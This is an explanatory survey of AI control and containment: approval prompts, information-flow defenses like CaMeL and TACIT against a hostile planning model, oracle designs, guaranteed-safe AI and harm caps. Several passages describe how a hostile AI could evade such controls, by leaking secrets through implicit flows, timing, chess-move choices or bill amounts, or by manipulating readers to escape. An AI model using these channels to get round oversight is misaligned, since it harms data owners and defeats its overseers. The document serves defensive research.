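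When a policy is too strict for a legitimate task, the system can ask the user to approve the action. Safety then often depends on the user inspecting the action rather than on limits to what it can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that someone who isn't a computer expert may not understand the commands they have to approve, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

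People also stop paying attention. If an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the user would see an attack about once every eleven months and have little practice at refusing. Willison and Beurer-Kellner et al. both consider this fatigue a serious weakness, but neither measures how often users of such agents approve attacks.

Asking users fewer and narrower questions should help. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing harmless reads automatically, asking for a quick confirmation of changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. A question such as "Is this Bob's address?" is easier to answer than "May I run this program?" *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which an approval names the exact bytes that will run, and whoever writes them cannot also run them. This prevents anyone from swapping the program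 after approval, but the approver still has to know whether it is safe.

### If the planning model is hostile

CaMeL and FIDES mainly protect a benign model from attacks by other people. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues explicitly trust the language model and the user. CaMeL keeps hostile text away from its planner, but this doesn't help if the planner itself pursues harmful goals.

Rules about where a value came from then offer much less protection. FIDES labels the planner's output according to what the planner has read. If the planner has read only the user's request, all its output counts as trusted, even a thief's account number that was not in the request. A rule that payments may go only to accounts on the user's list would still stop the theft, because it checks the value itself.

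| Restriction | If the planner is hostile |
|---|---|
| The AI picks one of eight options that a reviewer has examined | Holds, but expect the worst option |
| Payments go only to accounts on a list | Holds, if the planner cannot change the list |
| The account number must come from a trusted source | Fails, because the planner counts as one |
| Data read later cannot change the plan | Holds, but the plan may be harmful from the start |
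| A message goes only to people who may read its contents | Holds for direct copying, but information may leak through the choice of actions |

Garby and colleagues showed how a program could leak information past CaMeL's tracking. Suppose the program must not reveal whether an account balance is high. It starts with two public values, A and B, both true. If the balance is high, it sets A to false. Then, if A is still true, it sets B to false. B ends up true only if the balance is high. But when the balance is high, the program never runs the line that changes B, so CaMeL does not mark B as secret, and the program can send an email whenever B is true.

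Only a hostile planner would have a reason to write such a program, but Garby and colleagues' interpreter prevents this leak regardless of who writes the program. The interpreter does let the planner declare certain untrusted data acceptable, which a hostile planner could abuse to make harmful payments. They prove that this abuse would not weaken the protection of secrets.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed TACIT, the system described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, for a planner that may be fully cooperating with an attacker. The agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which capabilities (in seL4's sense) each piece of code uses.

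Suppose an agent has to summarize changes in secret contracts. The contracts arrive in a wrapper that the agent's code cannot open. The code can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no capabilities, which means it cannot write to a file or contact anyone. The result comes back in the same kind of wrapper. If the agent writes a function that tries to send the text elsewhere, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. A separate, trusted model writes the summary, and only the user sees it.

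Odersky and colleagues tested this with two models, each in 131 trials that included direct requests to steal secrets. No secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, one of the models leaked secrets in response to 8 of 11 malicious requests. The restrictions had little effect in two other tests of usefulness. Agents did slightly better with them at simulated customer service, and their success rate at fixing software fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent.

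The trusted part includes about 1,000 lines of reusable library code, but also the Scala compiler, the software that runs the programs and the model that reads the secrets. If the agent is allowed to start outside programs, the guarantee is only as good as the list of allowed programs.

TACIT also does not address timing attacks. A hostile agent could make its code run longer when a given bit of a secret is 1 and then measure the delay. At one bit per run, leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take 256 runs, so limiting the number of runs would help.

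Testing such systems requires a model that misbehaves, but most models refuse at least some attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if the model had already chosen it. The result then depends mainly on whether the surrounding software blocks the call. Even if the software blocks every forbidden call, a hostile planner can still misuse the permitted ones, for example by having TACIT's trusted model write a misleading summary of the contracts.

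## Whether restrictions on form can bound harm in the world

A misleading summary of a contract can have the same length, format and recipient as an accurate one. A syntactic restriction is a limit on an output's form that a program can check from the output alone. It cannot separate the two summaries, because the difference between them lies in the contract. This is the central objection to approving an AI's outputs by their form:

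1. A syntactic restriction depends only on the output.
2. Harm depends on the output, on whoever acts on it and on the state of the world.
3. Outputs of the same form can therefore differ in harm without limit.

### How far the objection holds

The first step is true by definition, but designers can restrict more than form. A refund program that looks up an order checks the shop's records as well as the AI's output. Designers can also restrict who receives an output. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a theorem checker that reads an AI's proof, reports whether the proof is correct and then discards it. People see only this one-bit result, so they never read any text in the proof that might manipulate them.

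The second step leaves out harms that occur at the interface, where an output leaves the system and a program can count the money moved or the bytes sent. A $20 cap on a payment limits the payer's loss to $20, but it doesn't limit what the recipient does with the money. Many of the harms people fear from AI come from such later events.

The third step goes too far, because any given reader can do only a limited amount of damage. That limit depends on the reader's power, not on the length of the answer. Suppose a gardener asks an AI whether to water the roses, and a general asks it whether enemy missiles are on their way. Both get a one-bit answer, but the gardener can at worst lose some roses, while the general might start a war.

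A short answer does give some protection. Suppose it has k bits, so there are 2ᵏ possible answers, and the reader has a settled response to each. If no response does negative harm, then

harm of the worst answer ≤ 2ᵏ × average harm of all the answers

because the worst answer alone contributes 1/2ᵏ of its harm to the average. A malicious yes-or-no answer can therefore do at most twice the expected harm of a coin toss that the reader mistakes for the AI's answer. That is reassuring for the gardener. It is no comfort if the general would launch missiles on a yes, since the coin toss would already be a catastrophe. At ten bits the factor is 1,024, and for a page of text it is too large to mean anything.

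| Output | What a check can establish | What the remaining harm depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a chosen theorem | The theorem follows from the axioms | What people do with the theorem |
| A chess move | The move is legal | The stakes, and whether the moves carry a hidden message |
| A capped payment | The payer loses at most the cap | What the recipient does with the money |
| A yes-or-no answer to a general | The answer is one bit long | What the general does on hearing it |
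| A proposed drug molecule | The atoms can bond in this way | How human bodies react to it |
| A persuasive article | Its length and vocabulary | Who reads it, believes it and acts on it |

Even in chess, where the rules cover everything that can happen on the board, an AI that knows a secret could leak it through its choice of moves. If it has two equally good moves each turn, its choice between them can encode one bit, so it can leak a 256-bit encryption key in 256 moves without playing any worse.

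### A byte limit and confinement

Suppose a company has a valuable one-terabyte file and lets its AI system send out at most 100 megabytes a day. The AI would then need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to send the whole file, however clever it is, provided that the limit covers every channel it could use.

A thief can send out a 32-byte encryption key at once, using about a three-millionth of the first day's allowance. To make that theft take a year, the company would have to allow less than one bit a day. Even for the large file, the protection depends on how much data the thief has to send. If the thief can compress the file tenfold, the theft takes 1,000 days, and if only 1 percent of the file is valuable, it takes 100 days. The company can set a byte limit without understanding its data, but it has to know the size of the smallest harmful piece to work out how much protection the limit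 gives.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. A confined program can pass information only to its caller. Lampson listed ways a program might get around this, such as varying how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can observe. The program could also encode data in the customer's bill, because the program's owner gets a copy. Lampson thought restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". If the bill can be any whole number of cents from $0 to $10.23, it carries ten bits, and 26 bills are enough to leak a 256-bit key.

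Lampson's stricter remedy was to let the customer determine everything that goes into such channels and have the operating system enforce that choice, if necessary by slowing the program down. He expected this to take considerable resources and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing the covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance. The time protection developed for seL4 is a later attempt at the same problem.

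Even perfect confinement doesn't prevent a program from giving the customer a wrong answer. Lampson knew of no general technical solution for a program that doesn't perform as advertised, short of certifying it. He noted that the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence when claiming compensation. Compensation can make up for a faulty invoice, but not for an answer that starts a war.

### AI systems that only answer questions

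In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that even this narrow approach poses considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

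One of their two designs is a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a list of answers people believe are safe. Where a list is impractical, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They don't say how to measure that length, which depends on the reader and is only one bit for the general.

Combining short answers can also be dangerous. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to verify and reward each answer before asking the next question. The oracle must also care only about its next reward, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous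 message over many answers.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers but removes the incentive to manipulate readers. Usually the system shuts the oracle down without a reward, and then people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system instead hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

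Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was public, the company made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones.

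An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for that company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would come true only because the oracle had made it. So a number in the right format can be accurate and still manipulate the market.

The counterfactual oracle avoids this, but its safety depends on an assumption rather than on the form of its answers. The assumption is that the oracle optimizes only for the reward on the current question. If training has given it some other aim, nothing stops it from writing a manipulative answer. The oracle also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Scoring an answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, would require people to test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.

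*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version that hides answers only in the AI's planning model, so none has to be withheld from real users. The paper also points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that readers can prevent from coming true.

### Whether a checkable output can be powerful

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that safe outputs are too weak to matter. The essay is about "pivotal" outputs, which are powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. Such an output must use knowledge that people lack, because otherwise people could have acted without the AI. But without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the output will do. In his example, someone from the thirteenth century could study the correct design for an air conditioner and still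 not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody knew then.

The argument is convincing for plans whose effects pass through human minds or other things that people understand poorly. It is weaker where people can check a result without understanding how it was produced. The person from the thirteenth century could switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but would not learn from this that the refrigerant was poisonous.

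Formal proofs are a better exception, because a proof covers every case of the statement it proves, and people can rely on a checked proof without reading it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the approach to all problems in the class NP, where a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer given a suitable certificate. For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable can be very hard.

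Yudkowsky took this exception seriously. In a debate quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, he said that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else", though he wouldn't know how to build a theorem-proving AI safely. The main difficulty is finding a theorem that valuable. A one-bit answer can tell people that a design with certain properties exists, but to build it they need the design itself, which gives a hostile AI much more room to cause harm.

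Most users also don't need outputs that save the world. A valid timetable or a proof about an encryption library is useful without being pivotal. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to expect checkable outputs to solve the problem of superintelligence, but it isn't a reason to avoid them for tasks like granting refunds.

### Adding a model of the world

If harm depends on the world, a proof about harm has to include a description of the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed requiring AI systems to prove that the actions they recommend are safe, with secure hardware blocking any action that lacks a proof. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

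They compared this with drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy the authorities before it can sell a drug. Tegmark repeated the comparison in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he said that advanced AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. But drug companies rely on clinical trials because they can't prove from a molecule's structure that it is safe, so the comparison supports requiring evidence of safety better than it supports requiring proof.

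Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues described a general form of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that model. They accepted the objection's main point, that without a world model a verifier can only relate outputs to inputs, whereas people often care about outcomes.

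They ranked world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 5 has no model at all, because the specification must hold in every possible world. This is the strongest form of bounded approval, and a capped payment comes close to it. At the lower levels, the verifier proves

h(y, s) ≤ L, for every state s that the model allows

where h(y, s) is the harm that output y does in state s, and L is the limit. The guarantee can fail in any real state that the model leaves out.

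Dalrymple and colleagues proposed allowing for errors in the model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. One of their suggestions is therefore to approve an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

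The formula needs an ε that holds for the plan in question. An engineer might find that a model is wrong in one of every thousand ordinary situations, but an AI that searches for high-scoring plans may reach the situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues raised a similar problem with measurable substitutes for harm, which can stop tracking real harm when an AI optimizes against them.

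People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested listing possible behaviors for each person and proving safety for all of them. The verifier must then reject a yes from the system if a general's list includes launching missiles in response, but if the list omits this, the proof doesn't cover a general who does it. They also acknowledged that judging whether a chatbot's advice is harmful requires a very detailed world model, and that even a perfect model of physics can't show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

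They answered critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably. This doesn't follow, because the AI only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works. The verifier faces the defender's dilemma again, since its model has to cover every plan the AI might propose.

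### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. Engineers proved that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the craft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

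Biology is even harder to model. Dickson noted that one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critical talk, likens the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A reader objected that Dickson was attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. The objection is fair for that proposal, but Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted an AI to verify that any sequence has a low risk of harmful uses. The list doesn't protect against a new pathogen that isn't on it, and verifying the risk of any sequence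 requires the biological knowledge that Dickson says is missing.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of verifying arbitrary ones, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Another commenter agreed that this could work for protecting a program from attack, but said it couldn't prove that the program never harms anything else. A series of innocent-looking requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system that the program might affect.

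Omohundro then said his main aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that a system never leaks its encryption keys. This is much more achievable, because engineers choose what they build and can write down what it must not do. It doesn't cover what an AI does outside the protected infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding elsewhere was potentially a huge problem.

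Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weaker objection than Dickson's, because designers can choose easy cases, as Omohundro suggested, and an AI can do the searching, although neither approach helps if the world model is wrong.

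### What became of the British program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safety since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. It originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

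In November 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialized AI for the program. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that water systems and power grids now make over the internet.

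In May 2026, the program's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program instead funded tools that help people and AI write specifications and proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application.

The change is only weak evidence for the critics, because ARIA did not say that world models had failed. But the program has started with software, whose behavior engineers can describe far more completely than a patient's. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggested that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, but a consistent epidemic model can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

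Ammann also proposed specifications that compare an AI's action with doing nothing. Suppose 10 percent of patients die without treatment and the specification allows at most one percentage point of extra risk. A treatment passes if no more than 11 percent die with it. Deaths that would have happened anyway then don't count against the AI, but someone still has to estimate both death rates.

### Limiting the effects instead

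Designers can avoid much of this modeling by limiting what an output can cause. In the seL4 heating system, the controller refuses to heat the room above 25 degrees. Nobody has to predict which settings an attacker might send, because the limit applies to the heater. For harms that a program can count,

total harm ≤ harm per unit × units per day × days until someone stops it

If an AI can grant at most $1,500 in refunds a day and the shop takes three days to notice a problem, the shop loses at most $4,500. Spending caps reduce the amount lost each day, and monitoring reduces the number of days before someone notices. This calculation is useless if nobody can limit the harm done by each unit released, such as each byte of an encryption key.

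The bound on harm also fails when the harm spreads by itself. A trial of a new pill on 30 volunteers can directly poison at most 30 people, even if the molecule's designer was malicious. A trial of an engineered virus has no such limit, because one infected volunteer can infect others. A persuasive article can also spread, because readers can pass it on even after the publisher withdraws it.

Reversibility helps if someone notices the mistake in time. A company can restore a database from a backup, but it can't take back a secret that a competitor has learned. Shutting an AI down doesn't always make things safe. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car, which needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state if the main controller fails.

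A delay limits harm only if it gives a customer or an auditor time to discover the error. If a bank holds each of an AI's payments for a day and nobody looks at them, the money leaves a day later. Whoever sets the delay therefore has to know how long discovery usually takes.

All these limits make the AI less useful. Suppose a shop gets 100 valid refund requests a day, 90 for $15 and 10 for $150. With caps of $20 per refund and $1,500 a day, the AI can handle 90 percent of the requests, but people still have to decide on the other 10, which make up 53 percent of the money. If the shop raises the caps to $200 and $3,000, the AI can handle every request, but the shop's maximum daily loss doubles. Interruptions also make the AI less useful, as when the agent system Kairos held back several effects in one task.

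Narrow domains have the same drawback. An AI that only plays chess or sets a thermostat is easy to limit, but people also want AI to give advice, write articles and design drugs. Laboratory tests and small clinical trials can limit the harm from a drug, but they add years of delay. The general has much less time. The army could require radar to confirm the AI's warning before anyone may launch, which would stop a false yes from starting a war. But if the missiles arrive in 15 minutes and confirmation takes 10, the general has only 5 minutes left to respond to a real attack.
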